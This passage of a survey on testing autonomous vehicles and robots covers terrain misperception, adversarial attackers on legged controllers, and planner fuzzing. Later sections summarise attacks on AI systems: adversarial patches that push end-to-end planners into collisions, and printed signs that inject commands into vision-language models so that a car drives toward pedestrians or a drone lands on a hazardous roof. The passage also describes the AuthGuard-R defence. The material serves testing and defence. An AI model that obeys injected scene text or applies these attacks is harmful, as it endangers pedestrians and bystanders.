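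Robots with this software explored tunnels and buildings in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency. In the urban round, a wheeled robot drove 5.98 km with 0.2 critical failures per kilometre, which works out at one failure. A four-legged robot covered 2.85 km with 1.1 per kilometre, or about three. Thakker and colleagues don't break these failures down by cause, but they report that mud and water trapped wheeled robots and made legged ones fall. The robots couldn't recognise these hazards from the shape of the ground, because mud can be as flat as a path.

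Tall grass also looks like a wall to a robot that measures only shape. Cameras can help, since a trained network can label grass, gravel or rock by colour and texture. In one experiment in the survey, a robot that had learned from appearance reached its goal through dense, tall grass, while a planner that used only height failed.

The third source is the machine's own experience. The robot records how much it slips, tilts and shakes, and pairs these records with its earlier images and height measurements of the same spot. A network then learns to predict the ride from the view, without a person labelling anything. A common target for this prediction is traction:

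$$\psi = \frac{\text{speed achieved}}{\text{speed commanded}}$$

A value of 1 means no slip, and 0 means the robot is stuck. This slip also corrupts wheel odometry. Pan, Datar and colleagues (2024), in *Traverse the Non-Traversable*, point out that the gap between the two speeds also depends on how the robot was moving beforehand. A robot that reaches a steep slope at speed may hardly slow down at first, while one that starts from rest on the same slope falls far short of its commanded speed.

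For a legged robot, speed leaves out a lot, such as stumbling and wasted effort. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Traversability-Aware Legged Navigation by Learning from Real-World Visual Data*, therefore reused a network called the critic, which had learned to predict how well the robot would walk while its walking controller was in training. The core of their terrain cost is the drop in that prediction:

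$$T = V_{\text{flat}}(g) - V_{\text{terrain}}(o, g)$$

Here g is the commanded movement and o is what the robot senses from its own body. The first term is the score expected on flat ground, and the second is the score on the current ground. Using this cost and a colour camera, a robot learned to avoid mud covered by leaves, which is hard to identify from depth images alone.

A robot that learns from experience can step in mud many times and recover, but its developers don't want to collect examples of it falling off a cliff. The training data therefore has the fewest examples of the most dangerous ground.

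### How safe-looking ground misleads

At the same place, a learned method can miss obstacles while a method based on shape alone rejects passable ground. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability*, a 2025 paper, compared both kinds on a wheeled robot. In one trial, a learned method missed rocks under leaves and drove into a dead end, while a shape-only method was so cautious that it also got stuck. In another, the learned method rated a log as passable, and the shape-only method found no path because it rejected the surrounding grass and bush.

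Holes are hard to detect because of the viewing angle. Suppose that a sensor at height H looks at a ditch of width w whose near edge is d metres away. The line of sight over that edge continues downwards and meets the far wall at a depth of

$$h = \frac{wH}{d}$$

below ground level. Everything deeper is out of view. With the sensor at 1.5 m and a ditch 0.6 m wide, the vehicle can see 12 cm of the far wall from 7.3 m away and less than 2 cm from 51 m. A shallow rut and a ditch two metres deep look the same from there.

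Thakker and colleagues treat a gap with too few ground points as a hole. This rule is sensible, but it can mark sensor blind spots as holes. It can also miss a ditch overgrown with grass, because the grass can fill the gap with points at about the height of the surrounding field.

Crust over mud has no gap or unusual shape. Whether it holds depends on pressure, the machine's weight divided by its contact area. A 50 kg robot on four wheels, each touching 50 cm² of ground, exerts about 25 kilopascals. The same weight on two feet of 10 cm² each, as in a trot, exerts about 245 kilopascals. A legged robot can therefore break through a crust that has just supported a much heavier tracked vehicle, so one machine's crossing is poor evidence that a different machine can cross.

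Household robots can make the opposite mistake and avoid safe ground. A robot vacuum's drop sensor typically shines infrared light at the floor and measures how much returns. At the top of a staircase the floor is further away, so little light comes back and the robot retreats. A dark carpet can absorb enough light to cause the same reaction. If the returning light depends on reflectance and distance as it does for lidar, a carpet that reflects 2% at a distance of 3 cm gives the same signal as a pale floor that reflects 50% at 15 cm, which is close to the height of a stair.

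A black border on a rug could therefore confine such a robot, much as the salt circle confines Bridle's imagined car. Covering the sensor would free the robot but leave it at risk of falling down stairs. Sensors that measure the angle or travel time of the returning light depend less on brightness, although a very dark floor may still return too little light to measure. Testers should choose carpets by their infrared reflectance, because a fabric that looks black to a person can be bright in infrared.

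### What grip does to stopping distance

Even a correct map of holes and rocks is useless to a vehicle that can't stop in time. On level ground, the shortest stopping distance from speed v is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient, the largest braking force the surface allows divided by the vehicle's weight. From 10 m/s, a vehicle stops in about 7.3 m if μ is 0.7, which is typical of dry pavement. If μ is 0.1, as on ice, it needs about 51 m. Any delay before braking adds another metre for each tenth of a second.

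These are the two distances in the ditch example. On the slippery surface, the vehicle has to begin braking when it can see less than 2 cm of the far wall, which may be within the noise of its height map. To stop within 7.3 m on that surface, it could travel no faster than 3.8 m/s. On an equally slippery downhill slope steeper than 10%, it could not stop, because gravity would pull it forward harder than the tyres could hold it back.

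A slippery patch doesn't have to be long to matter. If a patch of length L lies entirely within the braking zone, it adds

$$\Delta d = L\left(1 - \frac{\mu_{\text{patch}}}{\mu_{\text{ground}}}\right)$$

to the stopping distance. Five metres of ice on dry pavement add about 4.3 m, which could be the whole gap between the vehicle and a wall.

Traction measurements can miss this danger. A vehicle at a steady speed on level ice needs very little force from its tyres, so its traction can stay close to 1 until it brakes or turns. A tester should measure friction directly by locking the wheels, pulling the machine slowly across the surface and dividing the pulling force by the machine's weight. If a steady pull of 98 newtons keeps a 50 kg robot sliding, μ is 0.2.

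### Learned attackers against walking robots

Legged robots can also fall after a small slip. Their controllers often learn in simulation with random pushes and sensor errors, and robots with the best controllers rarely fall in ordinary use. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a computer search could find failures that random tests miss.

The search trained a second network, the attacker, by trial and error in simulation. The attacker tried to maximise

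$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\left(-a_t + r_t\right)$$

where aₜ is 1 for every time step t in which the robot has not yet failed. The second term, rₜ, rewards the attacker for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its joints, and γ gives later steps less weight. The attacker could therefore make progress before it had caused a single fall. Another penalty discouraged sudden jumps, so that the disturbances would resemble real ones.

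In a first experiment with a simple controller, four kinds of random or fixed pushes caused no falls in 1,000 simulated trials. A learned attacker with the same force limit of 100 newtons per direction caused a fall every time. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and three succeeded.

The main target was a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal that had served in the DARPA competition. The attacker controlled three things, all within narrow limits:

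- It could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction and the turning rate by up to 0.5 radians per second.
- It could add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading.
- In simulation only, it could push on the feet with up to 15 newtons, to imitate stumbles and slips.

Any two of the three together were enough to make the robot fall, but no single one was. A tester who tries a slippery floor and an abrupt command only separately could therefore miss the fall they cause together.

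Shi and colleagues then attacked a real robot with false commands and orientation errors. The robot withstood errors of up to 2 degrees but lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees. Errors of that size are realistic, since the team measured almost 3 degrees while the robot walked normally indoors. However, natural errors do not follow a sequence chosen by an attacker, so the trial shows that such a fall is possible but not how often to expect one.

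Retraining made the robot much harder to topple. The researchers continued training the controller in simulation, replacing the random disturbances with the attacker in 5% of cases. New attackers trained against the retrained controller failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real machine. Retraining hardly affected how well the robot followed speed commands, with the average error changing by no more than 0.008 m/s across four simulated terrains.

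The retrained robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a mattress, where the original quickly lost it. The paper gives no success rates for these surfaces. In a separate demonstration, a controller retrained against pushes to the left was vulnerable to pushes to the right until a second round of attack and retraining. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety unless testers repeat it with different starting points and goals.

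The real-robot attack trials all took place on flat ground, for safety, and the attacker never altered the ground in any experiment. The experiment most relevant to terrain was a simulation in which the attacker could also sense the shape of the surroundings. The attacker turned the robot towards the edge of some stairs and then used the stairs to make it fall, whereas on flat ground it attacked at once. This suggests that tests on flat ground can underestimate the danger of a bad command near a drop. The ANYmal controller also uses 208 measurements of ground height, which the attacker left untouched, so the study does not show what happens when the ground causes false readings.

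### Planning on uncertainty

No rating of the ground is fully reliable, so a planner can account for the uncertainty. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) separates two kinds of uncertainty. The first is random variation. Two patches of grass can look identical but give different traction, and more data will not remove the difference. The second comes from unfamiliar ground, for which the network has few or no training examples.

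EVORA handles random variation in traction by predicting a probability for each level of traction, then planning with the average of the worst cases. Suppose a patch of ground gives a traction of 0.9 with 80% probability and 0.3 with 20%. The ordinary average is 0.78, but the worst 40% of cases average 0.6, so the planner assumes the robot will achieve 60% of its commanded speed.

To detect unfamiliar ground, EVORA estimates how common similar terrain features were in the training data. If the estimate is below a threshold, the planner penalizes that ground and steers around it. Cai and colleagues report that this raised the success rate in simulation and reduced human interventions with real robots.

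Avoiding everything new can be wasteful, or impossible if there is no other way through. Cai, Queeney and colleagues (2024), in *PIETRA*, instead switch gradually to a simple physical model, which predicts lower traction on steeper slopes and in taller vegetation. The combined prediction is

$$p = \frac{n_0\, p_{\text{physics}} + n\, p_{\text{learned}}}{n_0 + n}$$

where n measures how much evidence the training data provides for similar ground, and n₀ is a small constant such as 12. If n is 108, the learned prediction has 90% of the weight. If n is 1.2, it has only 9%, and the physical model takes over.

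The researchers tested a small car in an indoor arena with fake bushes and a ramp, which were new to it because its ten minutes of training data came from flat floor and turf. In 20 trials per method, PIETRA failed once, EVORA three times and the physical model alone four times. Differences this small could be due to chance. In all three EVORA failures, the car left the arena after turning wide around unfamiliar ground, which might have been harmless in an open field. The simulations support PIETRA more strongly, because its predictions on unfamiliar terrain were more accurate than either alternative's.

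A third method, TravSUITE, applies a related idea to a full-size off-road vehicle. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, trained a network on about four hours of expert driving to fill in unseen parts of the map and predict a range of possible costs for each cell. It doesn't separate random variation from unfamiliarity. The planner simply gives more weight to the worst costs, and the researchers call this treatment of uncertainty "rudimentary". They compared four versions on a snowy course of about 1.4 km:

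| Version | Interventions by the safety operator | Of these, collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network that doesn't fill in the map | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
| Filled-in map with hand-designed costs | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Full network | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Full network with extra weight on the worst costs | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |

The full network planned a path through traffic cones, which were absent from the training data. With extra weight on the worst costs, it went around them into the grass. The vehicle was about 6% slower as a result. The paper doesn't mention repeat runs, and one more collision would change the ranking. Its abstract claims 80% fewer navigation errors, which matches the table only if the weakest version's collision is counted twice. Interventions alone fell by 75%.

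### Ground made to look familiar

All three methods are meant for ground that a robot comes across by chance. If someone hides a hole under turf, the turf can look exactly like the safe turf in the training data. The PIETRA and TravSUITE trials did not include ground disguised in this way, and there seems to be no published attack on this kind of planner, so what follows is a prediction based on how the methods work.

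EVORA's familiarity check uses the measured height of the ground and the label that a camera network gives it. If a trap's cover reproduces both, the check should rate the trap as familiar. Unfamiliarity detectors in general share this weakness. Planning for the worst cases would not help much either. If one patch of turf in a thousand had collapsed during training, with a traction of zero, and the rest had a traction of 0.9, the worst half would still average 0.898.

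PIETRA's physical model can also be wrong about traction. In the indoor trials, the software labelled anything green as vegetation and assumed that traction fell steadily as the vegetation got taller, reaching zero at 20 cm. That formula would give a solid green block 10 cm high the same traction as a soft bush of that height, although the separate limits on tilt might still rule the block out. A better camera network would be harder to fool, but the physical model would still depend on its labels.

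TravSUITE becomes less cautious as the vehicle slows, so that it doesn't stay stuck behind harmless grass. An obstacle that holds the vehicle up could therefore gradually make TravSUITE less cautious about the ground beside the obstacle. EVORA could be deceived in the opposite way, because harmless but strange material on a good path could push the robot onto a worse one.

### A test course of matched pairs

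The direct way to test for deceptive ground is to build two versions of each surface that look the same but differ in how well they support weight. The weaker version should be shallow and padded, and a tether should hold any machine that could tip over.

| Surface | Sound copy | Faulty copy |
|---|---|---|
| Turf | On firm soil | Over a padded drop |
| Dry crust | On compacted soil | Over wet clay |
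| Leaves | On a path | Over mud or loose stones |
| Glossy floor | Dry | Covered with a thin film of water |
| Dark carpet | Continues across a level floor | Ends at a guarded step |

Before each crossing, testers should record the machine's predicted rating of each copy from the same distance. If the ratings match, the machine can't detect the fault from there, and its safety depends on what it does at first contact. Testers should also log commanded speed, wheel speed, true ground speed, tilt and motor current to determine when the machine began to slip or sink and how long it took to react. Some runs should combine a faulty surface with a sudden turn or stop, since the ANYmal attacks worked only in combination.

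A robot's reaction time limits how fast it can safely cross ground that it can't verify. Suppose that a robot detects a drop when its front wheels lose support, and has to stop within 0.3 m to keep its centre of mass behind the edge. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, it can approach at no more than about 1.2 m/s if the friction coefficient is 0.4, or about 0.7 m/s if it is 0.1. Both figures assume that all the wheels can still brake, so a robot with its front wheels in the air would have to go slower.

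## Testing what the planner does with a confusing scene

A vehicle with accurate information about lanes, distances, its position and its footing can still stop for no reason or drive into danger, because its planner has to decide what that information means for the journey. Testers can examine the planner separately by giving it perfect information about a scene, so that any mistake must come from the planner.

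### Defining a needless stop

Engineers write many planners as sets of rules. In Autoware and in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, one part of the planner picks the roads, another makes decisions such as stopping or changing lanes, and a third draws the exact path. Wan and colleagues tested the decision-making part. They expected its developers to have made it too cautious, because a single fatal crash can do a company enormous damage.

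To let software pick out needless stops, Wan and colleagues wrote down what should not affect each decision, and called these statements planning invariants. For a vehicle following its lane, the invariant is roughly

$$\text{every added object is harmless} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the vehicle does not stop}$$

A box or parked bicycle counts as "harmless" only if it is completely outside the lanes the vehicle plans to use. A pedestrian must be off the road and not heading towards the vehicle's path. Another vehicle must be following behind or driving elsewhere, with no sign of moving into the planned path.

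The search tool PlanFuzz starts from a moment in a simulated drive when the planner is behaving normally. It adds objects at random, moves any that break the rules to the nearest permitted place, and runs the planner. It then alters and recombines the arrangements that came closest to causing a wrong decision, and uses the results in the next round.

The planner's output shows only whether the vehicle stops or drives on, not how close an arrangement of objects came to causing a failure. PlanFuzz therefore reads the numbers that the planner's code compares. If a rule stops the vehicle when less than 2.11 m of width is free, an arrangement that leaves 2.2 m is closer to a failure than one that leaves 2.6 m, although the vehicle drives on in both. With this guidance, PlanFuzz found one flaw in an average of 165 seconds, compared with 1,278 seconds without it. A general-purpose software testing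 tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours. The method needs the planner's source code, so it suits developers better than outside testers.

### A clear lane that counts as blocked

One of Apollo's rules checks whether the lane has enough room for the car. It starts with the two edges of the lane and moves them inwards where necessary, so that each is at least 0.4 m from any stationary object on its side. If the remaining width is less than the car's 2.11 m, the planner treats the lane as blocked. With a box just outside each line, the remaining width is

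$$w = L + 2a - 2b$$

where L is the width of the lane, a is the distance from each line to its box, and b is the 0.4 m buffer. In a 2.7 m lane with each box 0.1 m outside its line, w is 2.1 m. That is 1 cm too narrow, so the car stops. The boxes are really 2.9 m apart, and a car driving down the middle would have about 0.4 m free on each side. On a single-lane road, it would wait there indefinitely.

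In a 3.6 m lane, boxes that touch the lines still leave 2.8 m, so objects outside the lane cannot trigger Apollo's rule. A tester who used only lanes this wide would miss the flaw. Autoware has a similar rule with a buffer of 1.2 m, and Wan and colleagues calculate that it can fail on single-lane roads up to 4.35 m wide, a range that includes the width of standard highway lanes. The 4.35 m limit implies a car 1.95 m wide.

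In a simulator, Autoware stopped about 10 m before two boxes that were well clear of the lane, and it was still stopped half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real Lincoln by hand along a 3.5 m lane marked out in a car park, with a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. They then ran Autoware on the recorded lidar data. In every frame, it detected both objects correctly and its planner decided to stop. The planner never controlled the car, but this is good evidence that the error was in the planner's decision and not in perception.

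### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14 in eight kinds of driving situation. They found nine flaws, seven that both Apollo versions shared and two in Autoware.AI.

| System | Situation | Harmless object | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | Vehicle following behind | Lane change abandoned |
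| Apollo | Passing an obstruction | Vehicle or object in front of the obstruction | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing an obstruction | Object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | Pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
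| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

Several of these rules use distance as a substitute for intention. When Apollo plans a lane change, it treats any nearby vehicle within 2.5 m of the centre of the new lane as being in that lane. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide, a car 2.11 m wide directly behind has its near side only 2.45 m from the centre of the next lane, so the planner abandons the change even though that lane is empty.

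At a stop sign, Apollo lets vehicles and bicycles that arrived earlier go first. It counts a bicycle as waiting if it is within 5 m of the centre of a lane, so it can add a bicycle parked on the pavement to the queue. Because the parked bicycle doesn't move, Apollo keeps waiting for it. Apollo has time limits that should end such a wait, but they failed to do so in the simulation.

The researchers checked every flaw by hand and confirmed that the Apollo 5.0 flaws were also in version 6.0, then the latest. They could not examine any commercial robotaxi's planner. They suspect that a planning fault caused the Waymo to get stuck near cones, because the car's passenger display showed the surroundings correctly, but they could not confirm this.

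PlanFuzz also gave the planners exact object positions, which a real vehicle never has. A box measured as 10 cm outside the line may actually be 5 cm inside it, and the buffer is there partly to allow for such errors. Slowing down for the boxes could therefore be sensible, but the uncertainty does not justify stopping permanently.

### What a fix costs

Wan and colleagues think one flaw, in which Apollo stops for an off-road object while passing an obstruction, is probably a programming bug that a patch could fix. The other eight come from cautious settings or rules, and relaxing these gives up some safety. A car 2.11 m wide can pass between boxes that touch both lines of a 2.7 m lane only if its buffer is no more than 0.295 m on each side. Apollo would have to cut its buffer by about a quarter, and Autoware by about three quarters. Either car would then have less room for a steering error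 or for a person who steps out from behind a box.

Wan and colleagues suggest making the buffer depend on speed. A car pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane drifts 0.295 m sideways in 1.7 seconds at 10 m/s, but takes 5.6 seconds to drift that far at 3 m/s. A slow car has more time to correct the error, so it could pass the boxes with a smaller buffer. The researchers leave the design to future work, since the right buffer also depends on the vehicle's size and the state of the road.

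They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects. This seems less promising because bins put out for collection could form the same pattern as an attacker's boxes. The car would also still need to find a way past the objects or get one from a remote assistant.

### Planners that score a list of paths

Wan and colleagues regarded trained planners as experimental in 2022, but *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) describes their growing use in commercial systems. An end-to-end planner may have no written buffer for a tester to look up, so its faults are harder to trace.

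Bouzidi and colleagues attacked four such planners, called DiffusionDrive, GTRS-DP, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense. Each one chooses from a fixed list of candidate paths, which has between 4,096 and 16,384 entries in the GTRS planners. A trained network scores every path using the camera images, and the planner takes the highest-scoring one without a final check for collisions.

A slight change in the scores can therefore change the path a lot. Suppose braking behind a lorry scores 0.51 and driving on scores 0.49. If the score for braking falls by 0.02 and the score for driving on stays the same or rises slightly, the planner may drive into the lorry.

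The researchers computed a patch for each planner, which required full access to the planner's network. They pasted the patch digitally onto other vehicles in recorded images, covering about half of each vehicle's outline. As a control, they pasted a random texture in the same way. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the chosen path led to a collision that was the car's fault, or to an unsafe time to collision. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing in on it.

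| Planner | Unsafe time to collision: no patch | Random texture | Computed patch | Collision: no patch | Random texture | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 4.9% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.5% | 9.3% | 10.9% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

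DiffusionDrive was the most affected. The danger came from paths that ran into other road users or too close to them. Its off-road rate fell slightly, from 1.9% without its patch to 1.2% with it. GTRS-DP hardly changed, but it already collided in 9% of scenes without the patch. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also use predicted collisions to score each path. They collided less often than GTRS-DP, but the patch roughly quadrupled their collision rates.

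Bouzidi and colleagues also report an "attack success rate" of 51% to 69% for the computed patches, but random textures scored 42% to 55%, so this rate is weak evidence about the attack. Their results for a single recording, in which no planner left the road, are weak evidence too. Every rate for that recording is a multiple of one twelfth, which suggests it had only 12 scenes. DiffusionDrive's rise from 16.7% to 33.3% would then mean two extra collisions, and the random texture by itself would have caused one extra collision.

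In another experiment, the researchers made tiny changes to the whole front-camera image, which would require access to the camera feed. DiffusionDrive's collision rate stayed at about 1% when the changes were designed to distort the network's internal image features as much as possible, but rose to 38% when changes of the same size were designed to produce dangerous paths. A test that only tries to disrupt perception can therefore miss most of the ways a planner fails.

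### What an open-loop score can show

These rates come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The planner receives the images from one moment and chooses a path for the next few seconds. The benchmark then calculates what would happen if the car followed that path to the end while everyone else moved as they did in the recording. Engineers call this open-loop testing because the planner receives no new images as the car follows the path.

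On the road, a planner replaces its path several times a second. Suppose a patch makes it choose a path that accelerates at 2 m/s² towards the car in front. After three seconds on that path, the planner's car is 9 m further forward than it would have been at a steady speed. If the planner switches back to a good path after a tenth of a second, the difference by then is 1 cm. An open-loop test counts the full 9 m in both cases.

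The 22.8% for DiffusionDrive is therefore the share of scenes with a dangerous plan, and it can't be converted into the share of drives that end in a crash. The crash rate could be much lower if the patch works only from certain distances. It could be higher because the first mistake brings the car closer to the patch, which then fills more of the image. The effect of the dirty road patch also depended on how many frames in a row it worked for.

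Open-loop scores work better for comparisons. Every planner gets the same images, so a large difference between two planners, or between a patch and a random texture, is informative. Testers can also use the scores to screen thousands of scenes with little effort and pick the worst for a closed-loop test.

Bouzidi and colleagues recommend a safety filter between the scoring and the steering but didn't test one. The filter could, for example, reject any path that crosses an obstacle detected by lidar. Its designer would have to choose a minimum distance from obstacles, and setting it too large would bring back Apollo's problem with the boxes.

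### When a model treats a sign as a command

Some experimental vehicles and robots use vision-language models to choose their actions. These models may cope with situations missing from their training data, such as a road worker holding up a handwritten sign. To follow the worker's sign, a model has to read text in the scene and act on it, so a stranger's sign can influence it too.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, measured this influence on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B. They set the models three tasks in recorded or simulated scenes:

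- In the driving task, the model used DriveLM, a method that asks it a series of questions about six camera images before it chooses an action. In one scene, the correct action was to stop for pedestrians on a crossing.
- In the landing task, a drone had to pick the safer of two roofs.
- In the tracking task, a drone using a system called CloudTrack had to find a particular police car.

The attacker knew the instructions each system gave its model but had no access to the model's internal workings. A search program designed a sign for each task, and the researchers tested the signs on images the search had not used. The percentages measure how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

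| Task | Model | Sign, images used in the search | No sign, new images | Sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-4o | 81.8% | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Landing | GPT-4o | 72.8% | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL2.5 | 66.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL2.5 | 92.5% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The introduction to *CHAI* gives 95.5% for tracking, which is higher than either figure in its results. The driving result for InternVL2.5 is also weaker than it looks, because the model gave the attacker's answer for a third of the new images without any sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

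Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead in new scenes because it reads text better. If so, a more capable model could be more vulnerable to signs unless its developers also teach it which ones to ignore.

The landing task was the only closed-loop test. In a flight simulator, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign. With a sign on the hazardous roof, it went there in 92% of runs, even though its view of the sign kept changing as it flew.

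The researchers also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle, under varied lighting and with another robot blocking the way. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in 4.3% of cases. The rate rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other robot and to 92.5% with one beside the route. For InternVL2.5, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. These are rates of wrong answers to photographs, not of collisions. For the control photographs, the researchers removed both the signs and the objects that carried them. A blank sign would have been a better control, because it would separate the effect of the words from that of an extra object.

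When shown one of the robot photographs, GPT-4o described the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, then gave the sign as its reason to drive on. That explanation may not match what produced the answer, but the description shows that the model had the information it needed to stop.

### Patches against vision-language drivers

A pattern can mislead these models without containing any instruction. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) added patches to 992 street images to make a model's answer match a description chosen by the attacker, which in the main test involved a stop sign that was not in the original scene. The attack computed the patches on other networks, so it did not need access to the target models. It succeeded 40.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 26.1% on its successor GPT-4.1 and 14.5% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. All three models have since been superseded, and the drop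 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 is too little evidence to predict how current models would do.

Guo and colleagues left out models built specifically for driving. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) compared three such models in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*. In a simulator, they put a patch on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing to try to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian. They put another on a highway billboard to try to make it recommend turning towards a concrete barrier.

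| Model | Unsafe recommendation, no patch | Unsafe recommendation, patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The patches mostly worked by making the models overlook the pedestrian, but LeapVAD also made bad decisions in some frames where it did mention the pedestrian. At the crossing, it mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and recommended accelerating in 68.4%. These figures add up to 116.6%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6% of frames.

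Combining several frames may not help much. The wrong recommendations lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, at two frames per second. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring the same result in three to five frames would still let the error through. The exact length of these runs is doubtful, because a car at a steady 85 km/h covers the 80 m from which the billboard is visible in 3.4 seconds. That is enough for only seven frames, yet LeapVAD's highway average is 7.8. The percentages are also based on recommendations in single frames, so they are not crash rates.

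### Separating commands from text in the scene

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes one defence, which is to give text in the scene no authority over the robot. In the main example, a hospital robot is taking medicine to one nurse station, and a notice on the way says to deliver it to another. The new route is safe, so a collision check would allow it, even though nobody in charge has approved the change.

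Before the robot sets off, an operator digitally signs a mission that lists the permitted robot, objects, areas, actions and times. The system then labels every piece of information with its source, such as the operator, the camera or a microphone. Text from the camera can inform the model's plan, but only a newly signed mission can change the destination. The robot carries out an action a, in situation s at time t, only if it passes two separate checks:

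$$\text{Exec}(s,a,t) = G_A(s,a,t) \wedge G_S(s,a)$$

G_A checks that the signed mission allows the action, and G_S checks that the action is physically safe. Neither check relies on the language model's judgement.

In 240 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, the models followed an unauthorised change of mission 109 times, and AuthGuard-R blocked all 109. Chepuri and Srivastava call these results preliminary and have not yet tested AuthGuard-R with a simulator or a robot. AuthGuard-R applies fixed rules, so more trials of the same kind would add little. The accuracy of the information given to those rules matters more, because the system can approve a delivery to the wrong place if localisation identifies the wrong room.

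AuthGuard-R would also do little against some of the attacks in *CHAI*. A car's mission normally includes driving across the junction, so accelerating towards the crossing is an authorised action at the wrong moment, and only the safety check could prevent it. If the hospital notice is genuine, the robot has to wait until an operator signs a new mission.

Instructions are harder to authenticate on public roads than in hospitals. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication needs a known group of trusted people, whereas a vehicle may have to obey a road worker it has never met. Removing all text from the images would also remove the text of legitimate temporary signs. They argue that the machine has to judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task. They list text filters, further training and mathematically guaranteed defences as future work and did not test them.

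In the meantime, a designer could adopt a simpler rule that text in the scene may make the vehicle more cautious but may never cancel a reason to stop that another sensor has found. This would deal with the crossing and the blocked robot, but it would also let anyone with a sign stop the vehicle, much as the protesters did with cones. For most vehicles, stopping unnecessarily is a less serious failure than hitting someone.

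### Testing decisions in pairs

Without PlanFuzz, a tester can still check planning invariants with the same paired runs that reveal needless stops. Each harmless change also needs a dangerous counterpart, because otherwise a planner that ignores boxes, bicycles and signs altogether could pass the test.

| Scene | Change that should not alter the decision | Change that should alter it |
|---|---|---|
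| Narrow lane | Boxes outside both lines | A box in the lane |
| Stop sign | A bicycle parked off the road | A cyclist who arrived first |
| Lane change | A car following behind | A car alongside in the new lane |
| Traffic ahead | A printed pattern on a parked van | The van pulling out |
| Pedestrian crossing | A poster with unrelated text | A person on the crossing |

Testers should first give the planner exact object positions, if its design allows this, and then repeat the run with the machine's own perception. For a rule-based planner, they should log the rule that caused each stop and the values it compared. For a planner that scores paths, they should log the gap in score between the best safe path and the best unsafe one, since a narrowing gap is a warning even when the choice is still correct. A vision-language model can give different answers to the same image and question, so testers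 should repeat each scene many times.

Testers can also move an object in small steps and record where the planner's decision changes. In Apollo's 2.7 m lane, the decision changes when the boxes are 10.5 cm outside the lines. Near that point, a perception error of a few centimetres could make the car stop for the same two boxes on one run and pass them on the next.

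## Testing the whole vehicle

A small perception error can change what a planner decides, but many errors never affect the vehicle's movement. An attack succeeds at the component level when it makes one module, such as a detector, give a wrong output, and at the system level when it makes the whole vehicle do the wrong thing, such as drive past a stop sign. Much of the evidence on the gap between these two kinds of success comes from studies of traffic signs, but the test methods also apply to altered ground.

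### What lies between the detector and the brakes

A car may still stop at a stop sign even if a patch makes its detector miss the sign in most camera frames. The detector passes its results to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame. Every detector sometimes misses objects, so the tracker keeps an object for a while after the last detection. Some vehicles also store a sign's location until they have passed it. The planner needs only one report of the sign, as long as it arrives while the car can still stop. The view also changes as the car approaches, so a patch that works from 30 m may not work from 15 m.

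Suppose that the tracker drops an object only after k successive misses, and that the detector misses it in each frame with probability q. If the frames are independent, the chance that a given window of k frames contains only misses is

$$P = q^k$$

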